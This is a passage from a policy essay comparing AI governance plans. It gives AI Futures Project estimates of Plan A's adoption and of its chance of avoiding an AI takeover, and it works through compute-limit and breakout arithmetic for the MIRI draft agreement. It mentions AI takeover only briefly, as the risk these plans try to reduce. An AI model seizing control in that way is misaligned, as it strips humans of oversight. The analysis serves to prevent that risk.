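Hamamoto reports that five members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of Plan A being adopted at between 3% and 15%. Eli Lifland, who compared the alternatives for the project, gives Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover, against 25% for a race at nearly full speed, but says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers.

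### The MIRI draft and the national imbalance

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, comes closest to limiting use. It would restrict training and research but leave the leader with several times as many chips as the follower.

While the agreement holds, the extra chips would give the leader no advantage in training, because both states could easily train the largest permitted model. The largest permitted run is 10²⁴ operations. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the follower's 1.5 million could do that much arithmetic in half an hour and the leader's 10 million in about four minutes. The extra chips would mainly let the leader serve more customers.

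The imbalance would return in an open breakout. In the worked example, the leader would still finish in 1.2 months and the follower in eight. The ban on research would stop better algorithms from shortening those times but would not lengthen them, so the follower's safety would depend on its ability to disable the leader's chips.

If each site held 100,000 H100e, the follower would have to disable 70 of the leader's 100 sites at the start of a breakout to slow the leader's breakout to four months. The leader would have four months to spare without disabling any of the follower's sites.
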